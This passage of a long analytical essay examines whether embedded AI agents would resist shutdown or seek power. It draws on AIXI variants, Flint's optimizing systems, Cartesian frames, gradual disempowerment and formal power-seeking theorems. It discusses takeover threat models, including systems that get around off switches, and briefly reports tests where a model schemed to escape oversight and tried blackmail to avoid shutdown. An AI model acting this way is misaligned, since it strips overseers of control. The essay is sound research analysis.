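In the bottom right cell, the agent assumes it will lose 2 points in each of the 90 steps after the switch-off. The pessimistic agent resists the switch-off whether its rewards are positive or negative, and the agent that ignores silent programs accepts it in both cases. Only the agent that counts the shortfall as death makes a different choice when the rewards change sign.

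Wyeth and Hutter do not claim that ignorance by itself justifies pessimism. When the lowest possible reward is zero, as in the second column, assuming the worst gives the same values as assuming death, and these match the standard calculation of an agent's expected reward. When rewards can be negative, the two assumptions can give different values, and the mathematics does not determine which is correct.

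The three agents have the same goal and evidence. Whether they resist shutdown depends on a convention for handling missing probability, which most people who cite AIXI in arguments about extinction never mention. Bensinger was therefore too quick to treat immortalism as a fixed feature of AIXI. For the same reason, AIXI is poor evidence that advanced agents in general will resist shutdown.

### Putting the agent inside its own hypotheses

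AIXI looks for the simplest program that would send it its observations. Rob B thinks an agent should instead look for the simplest lawful universe that contains something with its experiences, and should be able to revise its beliefs about which physical events those experiences correspond to. He calls these beliefs "bridge hypotheses". Xia points out that Rob B has not shown mathematically that this would work any better, and Rob B calls that a completely reasonable worry.

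Others have since done some of the mathematics. In 2012, Laurent Orseau and Mark Ring made an early and radical proposal, which they called space-time embedded intelligence. In its most extreme version, the agent is just a collection of bits on the tape of the machine that computes its universe, so anything that can change the tape can change the agent. In their paper on embeddedness failures, Wyeth and Hutter say this seems to capture all the problems of embedding, but they doubt it is a useful theory of intelligence, because it assumes so little.

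Another approach keeps more of AIXI and gives it hypotheses that can contain agents like itself. But a program able to predict itself could do the opposite of what it predicts. A reflective oracle avoids this contradiction. It is an imaginary device that answers questions about what programs will do, including programs that consult the oracle. If a program queries the oracle about whether it will output 1 and then does the reverse of the answer, the oracle answers at random. The program then outputs 1 half the time, so a prediction of even odds is correct.

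In 2015, researchers at MIRI used such an oracle to build reflective AIXI, a version of AIXI that is no harder to compute than the environments it considers. One of them was Nate Soares, who later wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* with Yudkowsky. This supports Bensinger's point that people who feared extinction were not relying on a mind outside the world, since some of them were working on how to describe one inside it. Wyeth and Hutter think highly of reflective AIXI, partly because it can be approximated by an algorithm whose answer improves the longer it runs.

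Self-AIXI, which Elliot Catt and colleagues proposed in 2023, is uncertain about its own policy as well as its environment. It looks one step ahead for the best action and relies on predictions of its own behaviour after that. Such an agent can at least represent the possibility that damage will worsen its later choices, whereas AIXI assumes that it will always choose as well as possible. But in 2025 Meulemans and colleagues adapted Leike and Hutter's dogmatic priors to prove that, on some universal machines and in some computable environments, an agent that plans a fixed number of steps ahead, as Self-AIXI does, never settles on the best response to its own beliefs. Catt and colleagues had conjectured that only exotic sets of hypotheses would cause such failures.

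### Joint AIXI

The most obvious way to embed AIXI is to have it predict its actions and observations together, as a single sequence with a single explanation. Researchers had usually assumed this would fail. Wyeth could not find a solid formal proof that AIXI cannot work as an embedded agent, so he and Hutter studied this version, which they call joint AIXI.

Wyeth and Hutter tested joint AIXI on about the simplest environment possible, in which the agent chooses 0 or 1 and its reward is the number it chose. They prove that an adversary who picks the agent's actions can confuse it endlessly. No matter how long the sequence runs, there will be later turns when joint AIXI's probability for the correct next reward falls short of certainty by more than some fixed amount. A person would learn the rule in a few turns. Joint AIXI has trouble because it judges its hypotheses partly by how well they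 predict the actions, and the adversary's actions follow no pattern that a computer could generate.

Scaling the probabilities up so that they add to 1 removes the problem. Wyeth and Hutter prove that joint AIXI then learns any deterministic environment in its class, even when an adversary picks the actions. They think the result probably does not extend to environments that involve chance, but they leave that question open.

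Together, the two results imply that nearly all of the agent's missing confidence before scaling is shortfall, because scaling couldn't bring the agent close to certainty if the wrong reward had much probability to begin with. For example, if the agent gives a probability of 0.6 to the correct reward and 0.001 to the wrong one before scaling, the correct reward gets 0.6/0.601, or about 0.998, afterward. If the shortfall means death, joint AIXI in this case understands its environment perfectly well but keeps expecting to die.

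The failure may never occur in practice. A deployed agent would choose its own actions, and Wyeth and Hutter do not know whether joint AIXI would ever choose a sequence that causes the failure, as the adversary's does. They have therefore not shown whether the simplest embedded version of AIXI behaves well or badly.

### Agents that expect to meet themselves

Meulemans and colleagues go furthest towards a positive theory. Their agents consider whole universes, each including the agent itself. The researchers prove that if such agents use a reflective oracle, the universes that contain them are among those they consider. The agents' beliefs therefore have what game theorists call a grain of truth, meaning that the agents initially give the true hypothesis some weight. Their predictions then converge on the truth about what they and everyone else will do.

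They also construct a predictor as an alternative to the reflective oracle. It can reason consistently about universes containing agents that use the same predictor. These agents can't calculate the value of their actions exactly, because that could take infinitely many queries to the predictor. The proof therefore covers agents that approximate the values and can look further ahead and make smaller errors over time.

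Agents of this kind eventually reach a state in which each does the best it can given its own beliefs, but those beliefs may still be wrong about actions that nobody takes. Like AIXI with its cliff, such an agent could keep avoiding something harmless, or keep resisting being switched off when it would have lost nothing, because it never finds out what would have happened.

Death also remains a problem for this theory. When its probabilities add up to less than 1, Meulemans and colleagues treat the remainder as the probability that the universe, including the agent, ceases to exist. But when a real machine breaks, the world carries on without it. In the discussion of his dialogue, Bensinger had raised the same objection to adding programs that stop to AIXI's hypotheses, because such a program describes the end of everything rather than a world without AIXI. The difference doesn't matter to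 an agent that wants only reward, but it does to one that has goals for the world after it is gone, since that agent might accept being switched off if a successor would carry on its work.

### What the lack of a complete theory shows

None of these theories describes an agent with limited computing power that learns, plans and changes itself in a world much larger than it is. Humans are embedded agents, however, and they became capable of building rockets without a theory of embedded agency. This counts against a critic who might take the missing theory as a sign that the dangerous agent is not a coherent idea. Rob B argues similarly against AIXI that humans do not routinely drop anvils on their own heads, so it must be possible to reason better about such things than AIXI does. Evolution produced humans without a theory, and companies that train AI systems by trial and error may not need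 one either.

The comparison with humans doesn't fully support Rob B's argument, though. One parent replied that children would make this kind of mistake if adults did not watch them. Others pointed out that many people expect an afterlife and still look after their bodies. Pain, inherited fears and other people's warnings seem to explain much of the self-protection that Rob B attributes to a correct view of oneself as a physical thing. If so, a trained AI system might protect itself well while having a poor model of what it is. Another might understand exactly how its computer works but do nothing to protect it, because survival was never useful in its training.

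The missing theory therefore makes it harder to predict either danger or safety from embedded agents. Bensinger can fairly say that his fear never depended on AIXI, but he then can't use AIXI's theorems to predict what an embedded agent would do. In the shutdown example, the embedded agent resists because it adds up rewards over 100 steps, knows that the rewards stop when its computer does, and acts on the total. A real system might look only a few steps ahead or have no such total to maximise. The critics are no better placed to infer safety from the oddities of Cartesian agents, because a 6% doubt is enough to make the Cartesian agent in the same example resist.

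A theory would help most with self-improvement, because Bensinger dismissed Cartesian agents mainly because they would not improve themselves. Wyeth and Hutter say it is unclear how even reflective AIXI would treat recursive self-improvement, since it still models an agent with unlimited computing power. Such an agent has no use for a faster computer, whereas a real agent would nearly always benefit from one.

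## The reply that the argument does not need agents

Some people who worry about AI catastrophe agree with the critics that the usual picture of an agent is misleading, and they have tried to describe the danger without it. If they succeed, someone could accept every objection to Cartesian agents and still have reason for concern, without waiting for a theory of embedded agents.

In *beware over use of the agent model*, Alex Flint, an independent AI safety researcher, criticises how researchers use the Cartesian model of an agent. This model leaves out the physical details of the sensors, the motors and the computer that runs the agent's algorithm. Flint thinks researchers use it so exclusively that they can no longer tell which features belong to the world and which belong to the model, as if engineers had modelled refrigerators as ideal heat pumps for so long that they forgot there was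 a difference. He still thinks it is a good model of the things that have unusual influence over the future, humans above all, and he doesn't want to discard it.

Flint distrusts, among other features, the idea of an unchanging algorithm at the centre of the agent, which describes people only roughly. If AI developers believe that intelligence works this way, they may build machines that do, so his criticism is less comforting than it first sounds.

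Others argue that agency is not a natural kind, meaning a category that exists independently of people's interests, such as a chemical element. On this view, calling something an agent summarises other facts about it, such as how it processes information, models itself and maintains a boundary. This summary helps us predict other people but may mislead us about machines. The view therefore undercuts any argument that a system will behave like an ideal agent simply because it is labelled an agent. It gives no reason to expect safety, though, because the facts about a particular system may be alarming whatever people call it.

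### Optimizing systems

In *The ground of optimization*, Flint offers another way of looking at things that shape the future. An optimizing system is a physical system that tends towards a small set of target states from many starting points and despite disturbances. The definition has four parts:

- The configuration space contains every state that the whole system could be in.
- The target set is the small group of states where the system tends to end up.
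- The basin of attraction is a larger group of states, and the system reaches the target set from any of them.
- Robustness means that the system still reaches the target set after something disturbs it along the way.

Flint's computational example is a program that finds the square root of two. It starts with a guess, $x$, and tries to make $(x^2-2)^2$ as small as possible by repeating one step:

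$$x_{\text{new}} = x - s \cdot 4x(x^2-2)$$

Here $s$ sets the step size. If $s$ is 0.05 and the first guess is 1, the next guesses are 1.2, 1.334 and 1.393, and they soon settle at about 1.414. If someone overwrites 1.393 with 1.8, the program continues with 1.354, 1.399 and 1.411 and ends up with the same answer, even though no part of it detects interference. Most programs would crash or give a wrong answer if someone changed a number they were using.

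Not every first guess works, although Flint writes that it can be any number. A guess of −1 leads to the negative root. With his step size of 0.001, a guess of 100 leads to about −3,900 and then to numbers further and further from the answer. His definition allows for this, because every basin has an edge. He says that a system pushed beyond that edge dies, and he describes an existential catastrophe as life on Earth passing its own edge.

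Flint takes the configuration space to be all the physical states of the computer, including both the program and the number, rather than treating the program as an agent and the number as its environment. The definition then requires only that the computer as a whole tend to end up with the right number in the right memory cells.

His example of a tree makes the point more strongly. A sealed box, 100 metres on each side, contains fertile soil, air and one tree. The target set contains all the arrangements of atoms in which the tree has grown as large as it can. The basin contains every arrangement with a living tree or a viable seed. Someone can strip the leaves, saw off a branch or even cut the trunk at its base, and the tree will grow back. Yet no part of the box optimizes the rest. DNA isn't a separate optimizer, because every cell has a copy and the copies do nothing without the machinery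 of the cells around them. Natural selection isn't one either, because it explains where the seed came from but doesn't make this tree grow.

Flint uses "duality" to mean how far a system divides into a part that optimizes and a part that it acts on. A robot moving a vase has a lot of duality and a tree has none. He also measures how easily a tiny physical change could give the system a new target. Changing a few memory cells could make the robot put the vase somewhere else, but changing the shape of a tree's leaves would require altering the DNA in all its cells. Flint thus treats the separation that critics object to as a matter of degree, present in some machines and absent from many optimizing systems.

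### The argument without agents

In a comment on Flint's essay, the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah restated the case for AI risk in these terms. A task consists of an environment and a target set. An object solves the task if adding it to the environment turns the whole into an optimizing system for that target. It performs better if the whole reaches the target faster and withstands more disturbances, and it is more general if it solves more kinds of task. Shah's argument has three steps:

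1. As AI systems become more general, people use them for more tasks of economic value.
2. The systems also come to withstand more disturbances, which may include people trying to switch them off.
3. Some AI may therefore form a strong optimizing system for a target that people didn't want, which would probably be bad because human values are easy to miss by a little and lose a lot.

This argument serves the same purpose as Carlsmith's fourth premise without mentioning power-seeking. It replaces the unwanted objective with an unwanted target set, and the motive to survive with robustness. Jaeger could deny that machines have goals of their own and still accept all three steps. Shah considered it a drawback that the framework can't distinguish an AI that is trying to help its user from one that isn't. He also noticed that his definition was too broad. An accounting program and an accountant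 together tend towards correct accounts, so the program would count as an optimizing AI. He suggested requiring the system to reach its target even if the human behaves differently.

### A boundary that people choose

It is also possible to keep the boundary between agent and environment without treating it as a fact about the world. Scott Garrabrant, who invented Alexei and Emmy with Demski, proposes this in *Introduction to Cartesian Frames*. He starts with a set of possible worlds and treats the division into agent and environment as one way of carving them up. Garrabrant, Herrmann and Lopez-Wild (2021), in *Cartesian Frames*, define a frame as

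$$C = (A, E, \cdot), \qquad \cdot : A \times E \to W$$

where $A$ is the set of the agent's options, $E$ is the set of ways the environment could be, and $W$ is the set of possible worlds. The dot stands for a function that gives the world that results from each pair. A frame is therefore a table with a row for each option and a column for each environment. The same worlds allow many tables. A company is the agent in one frame, while in another its sales department is the agent and the rest of the company belongs to the environment. Swapping the rows and columns makes the environment the agent.

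The agent can ensure an outcome if some row contains only that outcome. For example, suppose a company must process a batch of orders overnight and can choose among three designs for its computer system. Backup computers take over whenever the main one stops responding.

| Design | Normal night | Power cut | Engineers switch off the main computer |
|---|---|---|---|
| One computer | Done | Not done | Not done |
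| Backups in another city | Done | Done | Done |
| Backups that share an off switch | Done | Done | Not done |

The middle design illustrates the second step of Shah's argument. It ensures that the work gets done, but it has no desires and no model of the engineers. It withstands the switch-off because a switch-off affects the backups in the same way as a power cut, which the company wanted to guard against.

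In the table, the engineers are part of the environment, so switching off the computer counts as a disturbance. If we count them as part of the agent instead, switching it off becomes one of the agent's options, and the middle design removes that option. The danger is the same in both descriptions, so it can't depend on where the boundary between agent and environment really is.

Frames describe only what an agent could do. They contain no goals or tendency towards a target, so they can't be used to show that anything will go wrong. A reader of Flint's work suggested combining the two ideas by defining an optimizing agent as one with an option that leads to the target set in a large share of possible environments. The middle row fits that definition, though most people would hesitate to call a set of backup computers an agent.

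### What robustness leaves out

The last row of the table shows a gap in Shah's argument. A system can withstand many disturbances and still have a working off switch. The definition of an optimizing system also covers a ball rolling to the bottom of a valley, which is harmless, so robustness alone does not make a system dangerous.

Flint compares the ball alone with the ball plus a robot whose goal is to get the ball to the bottom. Without the robot, the ball still reaches the bottom after a push, but a barrier across the slope stops it. A good enough robot lifts the ball over the barrier. But the robot also makes the system fragile in new ways, since changing one bit in its memory might stop it or make it carry the ball uphill. Shah's argument requires the machine itself to be robust as well, but a machine might overcome every obstacle between the ball and its target and still stop as soon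 as someone cut its power.

Engineers might extend it by accident, as the company does with its backups. They could correct that mistake with a shared switch, so the mistake would be fatal only if nobody noticed it in time. The more serious possibility is a system that finds responses its designers never provided, including ways around a new off switch. It could find them by predicting the results of different actions and picking one that reaches the target. This is very close to Carlsmith's definition of agentic planning, so adding this ability seems to bring agency back into the argument.

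A reviewer of *The ground of optimization* made a similar criticism. The reviewer described agency as optimization plus learning, because an agent can steer many different worlds towards its target without knowing in advance which one it is in. An argument about optimization alone would also cover pandemics, runaway global warming and a particle accelerator that destroyed the vacuum, and these need very different remedies. The reviewer also asked for an example of an AI that optimizes without being an agent, since Flint's example of such a system is a tree.

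The reviewer is right that the argument needs something like learning, but learning doesn't require a planner. Bacteria, for example, evolve resistance to drugs without foreseeing them. Copies of an AI system could change in a similar way if people kept the versions that were hardest to interrupt, perhaps because those versions were also the most reliable. This would be slower and easier to notice than planning.

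The argument therefore still needs agency, but only in a thin sense. The system must somehow find new ways to reach its target, but it need not have a fixed boundary, an unchanging algorithm, a body or a life of its own. The critics attack those features, so the reply answers much of their case even though it doesn't remove agents altogether.

Flint's definition also leaves out some systems that matter. A program that solved an equation by algebra in one pass would be optimizing in the ordinary sense, but it wouldn't tend towards a target over time or recover from disturbances. An AI that wrote out a brilliant plan in a single step wouldn't count either, at least until someone carried out the plan.

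### A model that writes an agent

*Optimality is the tiger, and agents are its teeth* is a story about such an AI, a language model trained to predict text and answer questions. It has no memory between uses and no wants, and in one pass it can do no more thinking than a human does in about ten seconds. A user asks it how to get a lot of paperclips by tomorrow, and it suggests buying them online. When the user asks for a better way, it writes a short program that would prompt the model for a list of ideas, prompt it again for code to carry out each idea, and run all the code.

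The model writes this because it has learned to give good answers, such as a program that tries many ideas at once, and not because it wants to act in the world. In the story, the user reads the program and decides not to run it. If the user had run it, it might have crashed or placed a dozen orders for paperclips. But some of the model's answers might also have improved the program, by adding a record of earlier results or better error handling. Those improvements could have led to others, until a large group of programs was pursuing paperclips with great skill, even though the underlying model was no smarter than before.

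This argument drops the assumption that someone sets out to build an agent or that one develops inside the model during training, but it still depends on an agent. The essay says the catastrophe would come through agents, because few other things could destroy humanity so reliably. That makes it a poor example of an argument that doesn't need them. It does show that calling a model a mere tool does little to rule out an agent, because a tool that gives good enough answers can supply an agent's missing parts.

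The story is more or less worrying depending on whether people run the code that models write. A ten-line program is easy to check, but a day's worth of software work is much harder, and a system that does that much usually has to run its own code to test it. However, a program that improves itself also needs computing power and has to avoid accumulating errors, and its success at both is only an assumption in the story.

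### Danger from human power

Flint's own restatement of the argument, *AI Risk for Epistemic Minimalists*, leaves out agency, goals and the speed of AI progress because he wanted to assume as little as possible.

Flint begins by observing that every powerful system today has humans as parts. Courts need judges and clerks, and Google's search engine needs people to maintain its data centres. The Curiosity rover can do a few things on Mars by itself, but it affects the future only through the people who use its data. AI may soon give us systems that have power without human parts. People are good at improving what they can tinker with, but have never been able to tinker with human minds in this way. With the new systems, people could improve every part, and would therefore gradually gain power over years or decades. Flint thinks this should concern us because past gains in human power have,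 on the whole, increased the risk of an existential catastrophe.

The last step is the weakest. Flint refers to a trend over ten thousand years, but much of the increase probably came in the past century, with nuclear weapons, so the trend contains few independent cases. Some gains in power, such as the ability to deflect an asteroid, also reduce risk. Flint accepts exceptions and claims only that the risk rises by default. He supports this by pointing out that companies release AI at about the rate economic incentives would produce, which suggests that nobody has chosen a rate with safety in mind.

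Flint's argument also describes a different danger from the extinction argument, in which humans lose power to AI. He argues that humans gain power and may misuse it, and he says it doesn't matter for his purposes whether they lose it later. Someone could accept his conclusion while believing that AI will always do what its owners tell it.

In a more specific version of this reply, a person provides whatever agency the AI lacks. Suppose an AI is superb at breaking into networks and influencing people but makes no plans of its own, and intelligence officials decide when it should act and when it should hide. Stuxnet, the American cyberweapon that sabotaged Iranian centrifuges, worked somewhat like this, because people supplied all the strategy. With a far more capable tool, a small group might permanently take power from everyone else. The agent in this scenario is human, so the usual remedies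 for human wrongdoing apply, such as laws, access controls and police.

### Gradual disempowerment

Humanity might also lose control without anyone trying to take it. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that economies, states and cultures serve people fairly well partly because people vote and choose what to buy, and partly because these systems need human labour. Wages and other payments for labour have made up about 60% of US output for over a century, and consumer spending makes up about 70%. People can reliably buy coffee because many others can earn money by growing, shipping and brewing it, and the buyers have money because they can earn it by working too.

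If AI did the work more cheaply, this support would weaken. Firms that kept humans in charge of decisions would lose to firms that didn't. Workers could no longer gain much by striking. A state funded by taxes on AI profits would have less reason to listen to its citizens. Each change would make the others harder to resist, since companies could spend their new wealth on lobbying and shaping public opinion. Kulveit and colleagues stress that all this could happen while every AI system did exactly what its owner asked, so aligning each one would not be enough.

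They cite a related scenario from Critch and Russell, in which companies automate to act faster and then prefer to trade with other automated companies. Eventually these companies form a closed loop that does not depend on people as workers or customers, and nothing in the loop gives the companies a reason to protect human well-being.

In gradual disempowerment, AI systems that choose investments or draft laws would probably count as agentic planners by Carlsmith's definition, but they need not have unintended goals. Carlsmith focused on agents because they might resist efforts to repair the damage. In this scenario, the companies and governments that benefit from AI resist those efforts. Showing that no machine could ever want power would therefore do little to make the scenario less plausible.

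One objection is that people would notice and push back. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, argues that accounts of this kind include the feedback that makes matters worse but omit the feedback that would slow them down. He makes the same criticism of a scenario by Kasirzadeh, in which manipulation, surveillance, economic disruption and other smaller harms weaken society until it collapses. He argues that people act on what they expect, as bank customers do when they withdraw their money because they expect the bank to fail, so fear of AI could change its course before the predicted harm arrived.

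Kulveit and colleagues anticipated part of this. If a state taxed AI companies and supported displaced workers, for example, the workers would depend on the state but have less influence over it, because it would no longer depend on them. This is a good reason to doubt that any single remedy would be enough. It doesn't show that resistance would fail, and Jedlička is right that a forecast should include resistance. But he expects resistance to bring serious social conflict, so his criticism is a reason to think the gradual path is less likely, but not that the future is much safer.

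The outcome may also differ from extinction. Kulveit and colleagues describe a milder version in which people stay rich while most economic activity comes to serve purposes that have nothing to do with them. They would regard this as an existential catastrophe if it were permanent, even if nobody's standard of living fell. In the harsher version, AI-run businesses outbid people for land, energy and raw materials until many can't afford food. That could end in extinction, but only on the further assumption that governments and owners would let it happen.

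The remedies differ as well. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) classifies gradual loss of control as an unintentional risk that involves many agents and has no single defining event. Much of managing it would therefore happen after AI systems were in use, by deciding how society adopts them and ensuring people can still meet their basic needs. An off switch on each machine would do little to help if people couldn't use it without serious harm to themselves.

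## Whether embedded agents would seek power

The extinction argument needs some machines to seek power, although people could gradually lose control of the world without any machine doing so. The usual reason for expecting machines to seek power is instrumental convergence, which *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) turned into a theorem. The agent in the theorem is partly detached from its environment, so the theorem can be used to measure how much that detachment matters.

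### The power-seeking theorem

The setting is a Markov decision process, the standard model in reinforcement learning. It consists of a list of states, the actions available in each state, and where those actions lead.

1. List the states and actions without any rewards. If people can switch the agent off, one of the states is "off", and every action taken there leads back to it.
2. Give each state a reward. An optimal policy collects the most reward over time. A very patient agent cares almost entirely about where it ends up, because it will collect that reward forever.
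3. Shuffle the rewards among the states in every possible way, and treat each shuffle as a different goal. An action is better for "most" goals if at least as many shuffles favour it as favour the alternative, whatever the original rewards were.
4. Compare two actions, where the futures open after one include a copy of the futures open after the other. Whenever a shuffle favours the action with fewer futures, swapping the rewards of the matching states gives a shuffle that favours the action with more. The action with more futures therefore never loses the vote.
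5. Apply this to "off", which is only one place to end up. If the agent could end up in several other places, a patient agent avoids "off" for most goals.

In Pac-Man, for example, a player caught by a ghost stays on the "game over" screen, while a living player can settle into thousands of different patterns of movement. Staying alive is therefore best under most ways of rewarding the game's states, even though most of these rewards are unrelated to the usual score.

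Turner and colleagues define a state's power as the average reward an agent could obtain from it across a range of goals. Seeking power in this sense is not always best. In one of their examples, one action gives access to three end states, and another gives faster access to two of them. The first gives more power (3/4 against 2/3), but the second is better for two thirds of randomly chosen goals. They also caution that their results do not prove that superintelligent agents will seek power, since real agents see only part of their world and rarely act optimally.

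Later work relaxes the second limitation. Turner's thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), extends the theory to learned policies. *The Veto Variable* (2026) describes two further results. Turner and Tadepalli covered a broad class of decision-makers that need not be optimal, as long as someone could point them at different goals. Krakovna and Kramar argued that an agent which learns its goal in training is likely to avoid shutdown in a new situation. However, allowing for imperfect choices is different from treating the agent as part of its environment.

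In the original model, a state can describe the agent's body but not whatever makes its choices. The policy is a rule that applies to the states from outside, and nothing that happens in a state can change the rule or the rewards. This is true even of "off", a state with no exits where the agent goes on collecting whatever reward the state carries. The agent knows that "off" exists and is permanent, so it is better informed than an AIXI that can't foresee what an anvil would do to its computer. But the agent never has to consider that something might damage its reasoning or change what it wants.

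### A small case

A made-up case shows what happens when that changes. An agent chooses between "off" and a hub, from which it can reach any of three end states. "Off" and the three end states have independent rewards, each equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. The agent is patient, so only the final reward counts.

A detached agent picks "off" only if "off" has the highest of the four rewards, so it avoids "off" with probability 3/4. Shuffling four different rewards gives the same probability, since only 6 of the 24 arrangements put the highest reward on "off".

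Now suppose that the agent is embedded, so that things at the hub can affect it. With probability $p$, passing through overwrites its goal, and it ends up in one of the three end states at random. The agent knows this and judges every outcome by its present goal. Let $M$ be the highest of the three rewards beyond the hub and $A$ their average. Going to the hub is then worth

$$(1-p)M + pA$$

The agent avoids "off" if the reward there is lower than this. Because that reward is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, the chance that it falls below 0.6, say, is 0.6. The overall chance of avoiding "off" is therefore the average value of going to the hub. The highest of three such rewards averages 3/4, and a random one averages 1/2, so

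$$P(\text{avoids off}) = (1-p)\cdot\tfrac{3}{4} + p\cdot\tfrac{1}{2} = \tfrac{3}{4} - \tfrac{p}{4}$$

With $n$ end states beyond the hub, $n/(n+1)$ replaces the 3/4 in the middle expression.

| Chance that the hub overwrites the goal | Avoids "off", 3 end states | Avoids "off", 99 end states |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 75% | 99% |
| 0.2 | 70% | 89% |
| 0.5 | 62.5% | 74.5% |
| 1 | 50% | 50% |

Embedding weakens the tendency here without reversing it. The agent still avoids "off" more often than not, unless the hub is certain to overwrite its goal. But extra options do less to make an embedded agent avoid "off". With enough of them, a detached agent almost always avoids it, while an embedded agent's probability of avoiding it never exceeds $1 - p/2$.

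The result also depends on how the rewards are spread. Suppose that each of the four has a 90% chance of being very close to 1 and a 10% chance of being very close to 0. This agent is easy to please, so it gains little from choosing and could lose a lot if it ends up somewhere at random. When "off" is bad, it nearly always goes to the hub. When "off" is good, it goes only if all three end states are good too, and even then only with probability $3/4 - p/4$. Unless $p$ is tiny, the total is

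$$0.1 + 0.9 \times 0.9^3 \times \left(\tfrac{3}{4} - \tfrac{p}{4}\right) \approx 0.59 - 0.16p$$

This falls below one half when $p$ exceeds about 0.56. Embedding can therefore reverse the tendency, but only for some kinds of goals and only when the risk to the agent's goal is high.

### From useful to catastrophic

Avoiding "off" is a long way from taking over the world. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, separates three claims that people often run together:

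- Goal realization: some things, such as power, would make an agent more likely to achieve its goal, for a wide range of goals.
- Goal pursuit: a wide range of intelligent agents would be likely to pursue those things.
- Catastrophic goal pursuit: they would be likely to pursue them so far that, if they succeeded, humanity would permanently lose power.

Money would help Thorstad with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the rule of law. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) applies the same reasoning to survival, which may serve one of an agent's goals without serving its goals as a whole. The extinction argument needs catastrophic goal pursuit, and Thorstad thinks its defenders have mostly argued for the weaker claims.

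These distinctions apply whether or not an agent is detached. They apply to people, who are embedded and mostly don't try to rule the world. Embedding makes goal realization easier to accept, since a badly damaged machine can achieve very little, but it doesn't directly support catastrophic goal pursuit.

Thorstad also objects to the theorem itself. Turner and colleagues conjecture that optimal policies tend to accumulate resources at other agents' expense, but their proof is about keeping options open. An agent that wanted to save the whales would also seek power in their sense.

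Another objection is that the result changes if "off" is replaced with Dreamland, a large network of harmless states where the agent can count sheep in many different ways but can never leave. In the case above, putting nine such states in place of "off" would leave the hub with three of the twelve places to end up, so a detached agent would choose the hub only a quarter of the time. If defenders accept this, they must also accept that there is an easy way to make agents harmless. If they reply that a clever agent would see all the sheep-counting as much the same, they give up the state-counting that led them to conclude that agents avoid "off". This is a strong objection to reading 3/4 as a forecast, and it applies equally to detached and embedded agents, because the problem is how the modeller divides the world into states.

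Thorstad's last objection is that shuffled goals may not be goals an agent could easily have had. He values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Swapping the numbers gives a possible set of values, but luck isn't the only reason he doesn't have them. Similarly, developers don't pick an AI's goals at random. That seems right, although training can produce the wrong goal without shuffling goals at random, as in Carlsmith's maze. Thorstad expects such errors to shrink as systems learn from more varied data. He told GPT-4o to imagine being a superintelligence whose only aim was to cure cancer quickly, and asked if it would give everyone tumours to speed up the research. It refused and gave sensible moral reasons.

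A system's good answer to a question is weak evidence of what it would do given the opportunity. In a reply to critics of their work on how humanity might survive AI, the philosophers Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne point to tests in which leading models schemed to escape oversight. In one, a version of Claude tried to blackmail its supervisor to avoid being shut down. These cases suggest that models pursue goals, at least under test conditions, but they fall far short of catastrophic goal pursuit.

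In an earlier paper, *What power-seeking theorems do not show* (2024), Thorstad describes a "wise fool problem". The theorems concern agents supposedly clever enough to defeat humanity, but model them with tools too simple to represent a moral reason not to. Modeling the agent as part of its environment would not solve this problem.

### What random goals would favour

Thorstad draws on *Instrumental Divergence*, in which Gallow imagines a superintelligent agent called Sia whose desires are drawn at random from all possible desires. In a one-off choice between two acts, Sia is equally likely to prefer either. When there are more options or several steps, Gallow finds three biases in Sia's choices.

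- Sia leans towards acts that leave less to chance. A gamble averages good and bad outcomes, so its value tends to fall in the middle, while an act with a certain outcome is more often the best on the list (and more often the worst). In one of Gallow's examples with three acts, the chances of choosing them are 38%, 33% and 29%.
- Sia leans towards keeping its desires. Suppose it will later choose between *a* and *b*, and changing its desires now would make it choose *a*. Keeping them offers the better of two outcomes by its present desires, while changing them offers only one. If Sia is equally likely to rank these three outcomes in any order, it keeps its desires two times in three.
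- Sia leans towards choices that allow more choices later, like the agent that goes to the hub.

Gallow finds no general bias towards survival, resources, new technology or self-improvement, and shows how an agent can keep more options open by risking its survival. In his example, Sia can take a safe option that ends the game, or play Russian roulette, with a one in six chance of dying and another choice if it lives. If Sia's desires are random, it is more likely, all else equal, to prefer roulette, because that option leads to more possible futures. He concludes that the three biases support the prediction of catastrophe only weakly.

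The three biases depend on detachment to different degrees. The bias towards leaving less to chance doesn't require a detached agent. In an embedded agent, it may discourage self-improvement, because Sia can't predict what a more intelligent version of itself will choose. The bias towards keeping current desires can only affect an agent whose desires could be changed, so it already assumes some embedding. The bias towards having more choices later depends most on detachment. Those choices are valuable to Sia now only if its later self will use them to pursue what it wants now. In the hub case, $p$ is the probability that it won't.

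Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, defends a limited form of instrumental convergence. In his framework, an agent has more power when it can bring about a wider range of probabilities for different outcomes. He proves that if one option offers everything another does and something more, an agent with random goals will choose it more often than not. If the option widens the agent's range in every direction, as money or computing power might, any agent that prefers some outcomes to others will choose it and will accept at least a small risk to get it. Survival usually fits this pattern because a working agent can either do nothing, as a destroyed agent would, or do something else.

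But Tarsney also proves that many options can't be ranked by power without knowing something about the agent's goals. With four possible outcomes, one option might let the agent rule out any one of them, leaving the other three equally likely. Another might let it raise any one outcome's probability to 1/2, leaving the others at 1/6 each. An agent that values one outcome at 0 and the rest at 1 does better with the first option, which has an expected value of 1 rather than 5/6. An agent that values one outcome at 1 and the rest at 0 does better with the second option, which has an expected value of 1/2 rather than 1/3.

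Tarsney thinks his results are most informative about an agent with a good chance of near-absolute power, a prospect that would tempt almost any agent unless it already expected to do very well or seeking power had serious drawbacks. The results are much less informative about agents in a world like the present one, where even the strongest agents can't control everything and seeking power is risky.

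Parts of Tarsney's argument depend on the agent being detached. He assumes that agents are certain they will keep their goals and keep choosing well. His case for survival also assumes that a working agent could get the same result as a destroyed one by doing nothing, which he says is a slight idealisation. A physical agent that does nothing still occupies its machines, and people who fear it may still act against it. If the agent counts only what it could bring about after allowing for damage and changes to its goals, Tarsney's basic theorem still holds, but survival or money might no longer widen the range of outcomes open to it.

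### What embedding adds

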